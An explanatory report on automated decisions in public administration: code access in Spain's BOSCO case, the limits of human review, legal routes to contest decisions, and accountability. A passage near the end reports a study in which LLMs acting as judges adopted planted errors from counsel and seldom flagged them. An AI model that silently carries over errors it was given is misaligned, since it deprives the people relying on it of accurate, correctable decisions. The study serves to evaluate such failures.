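In Spain the dispute was about source code, the instructions that programmers write. The watchdog Civio had built a web tool that showed people whether they qualified for the electricity discount. Some users reported that BOSCO had turned them down even though the tool showed they were eligible. Civio told the court that it had found errors affecting widows, and that BOSCO required large families to give a form of consent that the regulations did not mention.

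Civio requested the code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it access to the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld that refusal. The Supreme Court overturned the refusal on 11 September 2025.

The government's first argument was intellectual property. The Tribunal Supremo accepted that copyright covers BOSCO but gave the copyright little weight. It reasoned that copyright mainly protects creators who need to earn back their investment, whereas the state had made this program to carry out a public duty. The court added that the government could limit any harm by making Civio promise not to share the code or use it for other purposes.

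The second argument was security. A ministry official warned that attackers who studied the code could reach personal data, including records of disability and gender-based violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre advised that releasing any application's source code makes its weaknesses more serious. The court replied that if this general risk were enough to refuse access, nobody could obtain the code of any public program. The code contained no personal data, and outside experts who read it might find weaknesses that the government could fix. Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

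The court also explained that a description of BOSCO was not enough, because it sets out what the program is supposed to do, and only the code shows whether the program actually applies the regulations. One error in the code can affect thousands of applicants.

The court held only that transparency may sometimes require access to code, and it told judges to weigh the interests in each case. Civio (2025) overstated the ruling when it announced that it now applies to any program that public authorities use and that affects citizens. According to Civio, the government still had not handed over BOSCO's code by the end of 2025. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests to other agencies and planned to record which of them resisted the ruling.

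Access to source code is a good way to find out how BOSCO makes decisions, because its rules are in the code. The code that runs a neural network may be short and uninformative, since what the network has learned is in its weights. Even with the code, outsiders have to test the network on cases, and they need to know what data the developer trained it on.

### When secrecy is justified

The Dutch government's fear that people will adjust their behaviour is sometimes reasonable. If a tax authority announced that it never checks expense claims below $1,000, it would receive many claims for $990. Secrecy helps when people can easily change the recorded factor without changing what it is meant to measure. It has little value when they cannot change the factor, as with past convictions in a Public Safety Assessment, or when the change is welcome, as when a borrower pays off her debts. The conditions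 for the discount that BOSCO handled were already in public regulations, so its code should have contained nothing new for a cheat.

Privacy can justify withholding the records used to train a model, and sometimes part of the explanation for a decision. If an agency investigates a claimant because a neighbour reported her, it can tell her the allegation without naming the neighbour. Security can justify removing passwords and network details from code before release, but rarely justifies withholding all the code.

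Trade secrets are harder to deal with when a private company owns the software, a situation the BOSCO ruling did not have to resolve. Before buying the software, an agency can require in the contract that auditors and courts have access to it. *Government automated-decision-making* warns that such demands might discourage companies from bidding. That is a real drawback, but if an agency accepts secrecy to attract more bidders, it shifts the burden to the people it makes decisions about.

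A good reason to keep a method from the public is seldom a reason to keep it from a judge, who can examine it in confidence. Secrecy is also easier to defend when the method selects whom to check than when it decides what a person receives. A taxpayer who never learns why the IRS picked her return can still prove her expenses with receipts. But an applicant whom BOSCO wrongly refuses may not know which condition she supposedly failed, so she cannot tell which document would prove the mistake.

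## Does human review catch the system's mistakes?

An applicant who cannot find the mistake in her own case depends on an official to notice it. Many agencies and courts promise human review, in which an official checks a system's output before or after it takes effect. To do this well, the reviewer needs time for the case, the authority to disagree with the system, no reason to fear doing so and, ideally, information that the system lacks.

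### The arithmetic of a busy reviewer

An official who has to clear 100 flags in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each if she takes no breaks. In that time she can check that the name on a record matches, but she cannot phone an employer or read a 30-page file. She may well examine a few cases properly and approve the rest.

Suppose a system wrongly flags 1,000 people, and an official must sign off each case. If the officials properly examine only 20% of the cases and catch 80% of the errors in those, they correct 160 flags. The other 840 stand, and the agency can truthfully say that an official signed off each one. Better training would help only a little, because officials who caught every error in the cases they examined would still correct only 200. Examining 40% of the cases with the same 80% catch rate would correct 320.

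### Do officials simply accept the machine's answer?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on the subject. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having somebody sign them, and none of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind all 41 documents that people can reliably oversee algorithms.

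Some research on human review concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People follow wrong advice and overlook problems the machine doesn't flag. Green cites London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it.

In experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the second experiment, participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm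 or a human expert.

Those two experiments tested members of the public. A third, with more than 1,300 civil servants, again found no automation bias, but it found no selective acceptance either. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made officials more alert to discrimination. Selective acceptance is therefore a plausible risk among officials, but these experiments do not show that it occurs.

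If reviewers catch more of the errors in one group than in another, review could make a fair system discriminate. Suppose a system wrongly flags 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers catch 40 of the errors in the first group but only 20 in the second. Review has reduced total errors from 200 to 140, but 60 people in the first group and 80 in the second are still wrongly flagged.

### Judges who override a score

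*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each case, the judge received a report with risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain the defendant, and details that the formula ignored, such as a description of the charges. Judges generally decided from this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

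Comparing judges with the formula is difficult because a judge who releases more people will usually see more missed court dates and new arrests, however well she predicts them. So the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 83 with the lowest scores. As in the New York bail simulation, nobody knew how the people she detained would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes.

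On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

Overriding a system's recommendations improves accuracy only if more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong, which helps explain why overrides so often do harm. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrides ten of its recommendations. If she picks them at random, she corrects two mistakes and creates eight. If she is twice as good as chance at spotting mistakes, she corrects four and creates six, so accuracy still falls.

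Human reviewers struggle to fix more errors than they introduce when a system is fairly accurate, but can do so easily when it is terrible. Michigan's automated fraud findings were wrong 85% of the time, so an official who cancelled ten at random would have corrected eight or nine errors. Evidence that judges make good predictions worse therefore doesn't justify letting a bad system run without human review.

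Accuracy was a suitable measure in this city because the law let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges must also consider other aims, so an override that looks like a poor prediction may be a deliberate decision to give more weight to something else, such as the effect of prison on the defendant's children.

### The Dane County trial

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court officers who decided on release saw the Public Safety Assessment in half of first hearings. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that decisions moved modestly towards the assessment's recommendations. Among people with a risk score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% avoided cash bail when the officer saw the assessment, compared with 58% when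 the officer did not.

These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% of those without it. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the scores distinguished risk poorly in Dane County and that bail itself had little influence on defendants' behavior. They estimate that cash bail would prevent misconduct by only about 5% of defendants. If so, even perfect use of the scores could not have achieved much.

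*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used 1,891 cases from the trial to test whether the assessment alone would have done better than human decision-makers. Human decisions differed from the assessment's recommendation in 30% of cases when decision-makers had not seen it and in about 25% when they had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve accuracy. Following it automatically would have produced more false positives than the human decisions did, meaning that more people would have had to post cash bail although they would have caused no trouble if released without it.

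The Dane County analysis and the study of the 62 judges made different comparisons, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, while the Dane County analysis used the tool's own recommendations, which were harsher than the human decisions. A formula can rank defendants well and still produce many false positives if officials set the cut-off too low. The two places also used different formulas, and Dane County's may have been worse. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

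### The cost of disagreeing

A judge who releases a defendant against the system's advice may face public anger if the defendant commits a crime, but nobody will find out if she detains someone who would have behaved well. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that adding recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame for a mistake.

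Public scrutiny does not necessarily improve human review. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before standing for re-election. The judges returned to their usual habits soon after the election, and defendants' misconduct rates hardly changed.

Supervisors can also make a reviewer's authority to disagree with the system useless by overruling the reviewer. *Risk Assessment as Policy* analyses a tool that advised US immigration officers on whether to detain people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. After that, officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

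The human reviewer may still take the blame when the system fails. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Detectives did not choose to buy the software, so disciplining them does little to prevent another false match.

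### What officials know that the system does not

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a technical fault that caused Allegheny County's child-welfare tool to show staff some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had information the score did not include, such as what the caller had told them about the child.

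The successful 10% of bail judges also seem to have used extra information well. In a survey, they put more weight than their colleagues on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. More information therefore helps reviewers only if they can tell which parts of it matter.

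Besides checking accuracy, review can give claimants a hearing with someone who has the power to help, even if the answer is still no. Many people think an official should consider their individual circumstances before making an important decision about them, and research that Green cites found that people regard decisions by algorithms as less fair and trustworthy.

Giving people a chance to be heard is a good reason to keep human review even where it does not improve predictions, but only if the official listens and can change the outcome. An official who clears 100 flags a day gives claimants no hearing. And a defendant jailed because a judge wrongly overrode a recommendation to release him may take little comfort in knowing that a human made the decision.

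### Checking summaries and drafts

A reviewer can accept or reject a risk score, but an LLM's output may be partly right, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. If a summary contains nine correct statements and one serious error, the reviewer has to find the error among sentences that all sound equally confident.

Between May and December 2024, Britain's Home Office tested an LLM that summarises interviews with asylum seekers for the officials who decide their claims. The department estimated that the tool could save 23 minutes per case. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, technical specialists checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete before officials used the rest. Of those officials, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries.

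According to a report cited by Byline Times (2025), half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. Some also said the summaries did not refer them to the relevant part of the transcript. However, TechMarketView's *Home Office AI tools reduce asylum processing times* (2025) reports that quality reviews found no adverse effect on decisions.

That favourable result comes from a pilot in which specialists had already removed the summaries they found faulty. Without those specialists, caseworkers would receive about 90 such summaries in every 1,000 cases and would have to spot them themselves. If a caseworker spends 15 minutes checking each summary against the transcript, the saving falls from 23 minutes to eight. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique by a campaign group, argues that checking can even increase the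 workload.

In April 2026 a parliamentary question asked how the department prevents inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris, a Home Office minister, cited the principle of the "human in the loop" and said that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim (*Asylum*, 2026). The reply does not show whether the official deciding the claim would notice a paragraph missing from the summary. A legal opinion reported by the immigration-law website EIN criticises the lack of public information about how the department measured the tool's accuracy.

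*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that some errors in AI-drafted legal documents are harder to detect than others, whether they are spelling mistakes, invented citations, missing precedents or misread arguments. A lawyer who does not know which of these her tool tends to produce cannot tell where to spend her time when she checks a draft. She can certify that she has reviewed it without knowing whether her review was likely to catch the errors.

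### When an agent assembles the file

The asylum caseworker at least has the whole transcript. An AI agent that prepares a case may also select which records to retrieve. An official who sees only the resulting file cannot notice what is missing, such as the claimant's note in the IRS example. Reviewers are most useful when they have information the system lacks, but this official has only what the agent passed on.

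A second AI system could check the first, though it may miss the same errors. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight LLMs played judges and received arguments from counsel that contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), but explicitly corrected it in only 9% of rulings under ordinary instructions and 25% when the instructions spelled out their duty to do so. An official who read a ruling without a correction would not learn that counsel had made a mistake.

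The models in that test also had access to the correct record, and some may have recognised the case from their training. Neither would help if the first agent had left out a letter that exists only in one claimant's file. To reveal such omissions, an agency can have the agent list every document it found and mark those it did not use. The reviewer can then open a few of the unused ones. The agency can also let the claimant check the summary, as the American Arbitration Association does with the parties to a dispute.

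### Better ways to review

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that reviewers over-rely on a system less when they make their own decision before seeing its answer. Explanations also reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but otherwise they can increase it. So a link from each sentence of a summary to the passage it describes is likely to be more useful than a paragraph about how the model works.

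Suppose an official and a system each decide 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and each is wrong in 10% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in 180 cases, which a third person can examine, and both will be wrong in only ten. This requires an official to decide every case in full. The benefit shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes, and an official who works from an agent's file is not really deciding independently.

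Auditing a random sample of files is cheaper than checking every file. If an agent omits a decisive document from 100 of 1,000 files, officials who compare a random 100 files with the original documents will find about ten omissions. This directly helps only about ten people, but the agency can estimate from it that roughly 4% to 16% of all its files have the problem. A larger sample would narrow that range.

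An agency can test its reviewers by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. If it planted 50 wrong flags in the queue of the busy reviewers described above, they would catch about eight, or 16%. The agency would then know that the 160 real errors the reviewers had corrected were probably a small part of the total.

| Design | What the agency learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision before seeing the system's answer | Which cases need a closer look | Takes as long as deciding without the system |
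| Random audit of original documents | How common errors are, including omissions | Leaves most individual errors uncorrected |
| Planted errors | What share of errors reviewers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Green would go further and require an agency to show that its form of review works before it adopts a system, then publish the evidence and obtain public approval. A test before launch cannot predict how carefully staff will check two years later, when the backlog has grown and the system has been right for weeks. The agency would have to keep planting errors and auditing files as long as it used the system. If reviewers still caught only 16% of the errors, it could hire more of them or flag fewer people, and if neither worked, it could stop using the system.

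## How can a person contest a decision, and who answers for it?

Planted errors and random audits help an agency estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss, but they rarely help the person whose file contains a mistake. She has to contest the decision herself, which means learning that software was involved, getting the reasons and the record behind them, and persuading someone who can change the outcome. If the software is at fault, winning her case doesn't help the other people affected unless the agency reopens their cases too.

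One dispute in Vienna stalled over the explanation a customer was owed. A mobile phone company had refused the customer, known in the court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a bad risk. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019, but it gave CK no further information, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that she had already received enough. CK sued again, and more than five years after her first victory, the Court of Justice of the EU was still settling what an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

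### Learning that a system was used

CK at least knew that a credit agency had rated her. The Dutch government did not have to tell people when SyRI flagged them, and a refusal letter from a public office might not mention software.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. It applies whether the software uses coded rules or a learned model. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about these decisions and permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A law that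 authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Organisations cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay, and a bank uses the score to decide on a loan. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself the decision, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally could not have explained the score because it would not have known how SCHUFA had reached it.

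The ruling applies where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, but the Court set no threshold. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies on the score that strongly, while one whose officers study payslips and approve 40 of the 100 probably does not. An applicant can't tell which kind of bank refused her, because only the bank knows how often its staff go against the score.

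Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it so that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, and the campaign group EDRi criticised the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

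### Getting reasons

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, so she had even less idea why the phone company had refused her.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data, because she needed that explanation to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is short and intelligible. A model's complexity does not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result.

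An explanation can be clear but false, and CK had reason to suspect that hers was. An expert appointed by the Vienna court therefore wanted her to have the formula and her own value for each factor. He also wanted her to have a list of other people's scores, produced by the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account against them. The Court of Justice did not adopt his list. It ruled that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets normally prevail. A judge can now check information that CK is not allowed to see, but most people refused a €10 phone contract will never go to court.

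### The AI Act's later dates

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that an official makes with a system's help. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a bank argues that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply because a loan officer made the decision, the applicant could rely on this right instead. The high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III include credit assessment, education, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Organisations that use such systems will also have to inform the people affected, assign competent staff to oversee the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

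Very little of this helps anyone yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 kept its original date of 2 August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk, so a person who invoked Article 86 today would probably fail.

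Existing systems have even longer to comply. Under the amended text published by EUR-Lex, a bank's credit model that is in service when the rules start to apply will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

The AI Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, which leaves out most simple coded rules. The Act probably wouldn't cover software like Robodebt's, though the GDPR would still apply. The Act's preamble says that systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, so the high-risk rules may not cover a model that selects tax returns for audit.

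### Britain, Canada and Italy

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British lender therefore has more freedom to automate refusals, and applicants depend more on challenging them afterwards. However, the Act treats a decision as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved, so sign-off from a clerk who approves everything should not count as human involvement.

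Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and it also covers software that only assists an official. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels a human must make the final decision, and at every level the department must tell people how they can challenge the outcome. The directive covers more systems than Article 22, but it is an instruction from the government to its own departments, so an applicant usually can't overturn a refusal just because a department skipped the questionnaire.

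Italian courts acted on algorithmic decisions before the legislature did. After a 2015 school reform, software assigned teachers to posts, sending some far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts those teachers had wanted. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in 2019 that the authority had to make the algorithm understandable and that judges could review it in full. In a second ruling that year, it added that software must not decide alone or discriminate. Italian courts treat such algorithms as administrative acts or documents, as Ferrari Zumbini explains in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, so citizens can demand access to them under the ordinary law on government records. A law passed in 2025 also requires public authorities to make their use of AI understandable and traceable.

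People may have a legal right to contest a decision but be unable to use it in practice. Chinese law allows people to reject decisions made solely by software, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had obtained information in court about a public authority's algorithm.

### Getting the record in American courts

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts count many public jobs and existing welfare benefits as property. To decide how much process someone is due, they weigh what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and what better safeguards would cost. This rule does not apply to private banks.

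Houston's school district scored teachers by comparing their pupils' progress in tests with what software from the company SAS had predicted. A teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS kept its code secret even from the district, so neither the teachers nor their employer could recalculate a score. In May 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He did not think SAS had to give up its trade secret; the district could instead stop making such serious decisions with a formula that nobody could check. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

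Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The state called the formula behind the cuts a trade secret until a court ordered its disclosure. The litigation then revealed that the state had based the formula on past cases but had thrown out about two-thirds of the records because they were incomplete or made no sense, a problem that no refusal letter would have mentioned. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He also required the state to make sure that people had a suitable representative, since many of them could not have run an appeal alone.

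### A rule the public never saw

Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 a state assessor entered her answers to a questionnaire into a new computer program, which allotted her 32 hours, although her condition had not improved. The assessor could neither change the result nor explain it.

Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of Dobbs and others. During the litigation they learned that a vendor had coded cerebral palsy wrongly and that the program did not properly account for diabetes. These errors affected hundreds of people. The state courts blocked the program because the agency had not properly told the public that it was changing how it allotted care, not because of the errors. Unlike an individual appeal, this removed the rule for everyone, and nobody had to prove an error in her own score.

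In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described how software can bypass two protections in American law. The public can comment on a general rule before an agency adopts it, and an individual can have a hearing when an official applies the rule to her. But a programmer who translates a policy into code may change it without public comment, and the program then applies the changed policy without a hearing. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007.

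Citron proposed that agencies publish their code, test it against the law and keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer. Most of her proposals suit coded rules better than learned models. For example, an audit trail can identify the line of code that cut someone's care in a rule-based system, but not in a neural network, which has no such line.

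### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new version is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Organisations must give notice when software materially influences an important decision, such as one on a loan, a university place or a public benefit. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation has 30 days to explain it and the software's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the original evidence and may not simply defer to the software.

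As written, this is a better definition of human review than most laws offer, but the law has large gaps. A person can correct the income on her file but not the score that the system calculated from it. The law exempts both fraud prevention and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, so it might not cover an AI agent that left a decisive letter out of a summary.

She also cannot sue under the new law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), he has agreed not to do so until a federal court rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, which must file its main motion within 28 days of the final regulations. The state published draft regulations in August 2026 and set a hearing for 26 October, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The agreement also covers violations that occur while the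 court is deciding, so a company that breaks the law in January may never be penalized for it.

California's privacy regulator has similar rules, which businesses must follow from the same date. These rules apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. The federal government opposes such state laws, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint against Colorado's original act in April 2026, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

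### Few appeals, many errors

Figures from American health insurance suggest that a low number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are sound, although agencies sometimes cite it. In 2023, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older people fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment, according to the research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of these refusals, leaving roughly 2.8 million unchallenged. The insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved.

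Lawyers suing the insurer UnitedHealth challenged its use of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They claimed that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that the program therefore had an error rate of 90%. They also claimed that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth replied that the program guides its staff and does not decide on coverage.

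The share of appeals that succeed can be higher than the share of all decisions that are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. Of those 2,000, 10% appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed. Of the other 8,000, 1% appeal, and 5% of their appeals succeed. In total, 164 of 280 appeals succeed, or about 59%, although 20% of the refusals were wrong.

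| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Successful appeals | 160 | 4 | 164 |

The true error rate is 20%, and 1,840 wrong refusals still stand. The agency could report that 97% of people accepted its decision, and a critic could report that 59% of appeals succeeded, but neither figure is close to the true error rate. To estimate that rate, the agency would have to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody challenged.

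People have good reasons not to appeal. Researchers use the term "administrative burden" for the learning, effort and stress of dealing with an institution. Someone who has lost $200 may not spend three days collecting documents to get it back, even if she is certain to win. Illness or difficulty reading can make an appeal harder for the people who most need the money. Some people also assume that a computer's calculation must be right.

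### One appeal, thousands of cases

A tribunal normally decides only the case before it. An agency that loses can pay that claimant and apply the same rule to the next one, as an Australian agency did after a tribunal rejected income averaging in 2017. It can also drop a case it expects to lose, so that no court rules on the method. If few people appeal, both responses cost less than repairing the system.

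The Houston district had another reason for not promptly correcting a teacher's score, even when it knew of an error. Its software calculated each score in relation to the others, so correcting one could change many more.

Class actions deal with this better because one judgment can cover everyone affected by the same rule. The Idaho case covered about 4,000 people. But class actions take years and need a lawyer willing to start one. A regulator or ombudsman can investigate without waiting for someone to sue, but the investigation depends on the agency telling the truth.

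An agency could also use a successful appeal to find other people affected by the same error. If a tribunal finds that a program has miscoded cerebral palsy, staff can search the records for everyone with that diagnosis and recalculate their hours of care. With coded rules this might take an afternoon, because the program made the same mistake each time. An LLM might misread one claimant's letter and understand a similar one, so a search for a diagnosis or a phrase would not find all the affected files. The agency would have to reread a sample of files to estimate how widespread the error is. Few laws require an agency to look for others harmed by an error, although usually only the agency can find them.

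### Who answers?

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a person harmed by a decision can't reach anyone responsible for it. One of his examples is an airline passenger whose flight is cancelled. The employee at the gate has to follow company policy and can't change it. The passenger has no way to speak to whoever wrote the policy, so she gets angry at the employee, and the policy's writer never hears her complaint.

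Dobbs was in the same position. The assessor had asked the questions but did not control the hours. The agency had chosen the program, outside researchers had designed the method, a vendor had written the faulty code, and the legislature controlled the money. Each could truthfully point to a decision that someone else had made.

Such an arrangement isn't always deliberate, and it has some benefits. A clerk who cannot bend a rule can't sell exceptions to it, and she doesn't have to fear every angry applicant. Letting every official override the software would also bring back the inconsistency that rules are meant to prevent. The problem for Davies's passenger is that her complaint can't reach anybody able to change the policy.

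The simplest way to ensure that someone answers for a decision is to make the organisation that issued it responsible for all of it. Dobbs would complain to the agency, which would have to correct her hours whoever had caused the error, and could then claim its costs from the vendor. She wouldn't have to work out which company wrote which part of the program. The agency would also have a reason to demand test results and access to the code before signing a contract. In the *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice went further and made the supplier of the score answerable as well, because the bank couldn't explain the score.

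In discrimination lawsuits, Colorado's new law divides responsibility according to each party's fault. It also voids contract terms that shift a party's liability for its own discrimination to the other party. A developer is generally not liable if a customer uses its system in a way the developer did not intend. This is fair between companies, but a claimant may have to wait while they argue about which uses the manual covered.

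Individual officials should answer for what they could have changed. It makes little sense to discipline someone who had five minutes and an incomplete summary to decide a case, but it can make sense to discipline a manager who set the five-minute target or ignored a warning that the system was wrong. In practice, it is easier to prove that an official lied than that she approved a bad design. The two officials found corrupt over Robodebt had misled others about the scheme, which is a narrower fault than building it.

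However, an agency can't answer for everything. If a statute sets a fourfold penalty, a claims office has to impose the penalty even after fixing its software, and only the legislature or a court can remove it.

### What an AI agent must leave behind

An appeal against an AI agent's work needs a kind of record that paper offices never had to keep. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill about the IRS pilot, gives a hypothetical example. A taxpayer whose return is on hold replies that she has moved and sends proof of her new address, including her lease and a letter from her employer. The agent summarizes these only as "address documents provided". An employee reads the summary and keeps the hold in place. The taxpayer cannot tell whether he saw her employer's letter, and may not know to ask.

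If the agency keeps only the summary and the decision, an appeal tribunal can't tell either. It would need at least these items:

| What the agency keeps | What the taxpayer can then establish |
|---|---|
| Her original documents, with the dates they arrived | Whether her evidence was there in time |
| The agent's searches, and the documents it opened or skipped | Whether it read the employer's letter |
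| Its instructions, the model version and the rules in force that day | Whether it applied the right test |
| The summary as the employee saw it, with any edits | What he knew when he decided |
| His own reasons, and which originals he opened | Whether a person considered her answer |

The agency has to save these items at the time because it can't reliably reconstruct them by rerunning the agent. An LLM may produce a different summary from the same letter, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model. An explanation the agent generates afterwards can't replace the record either.

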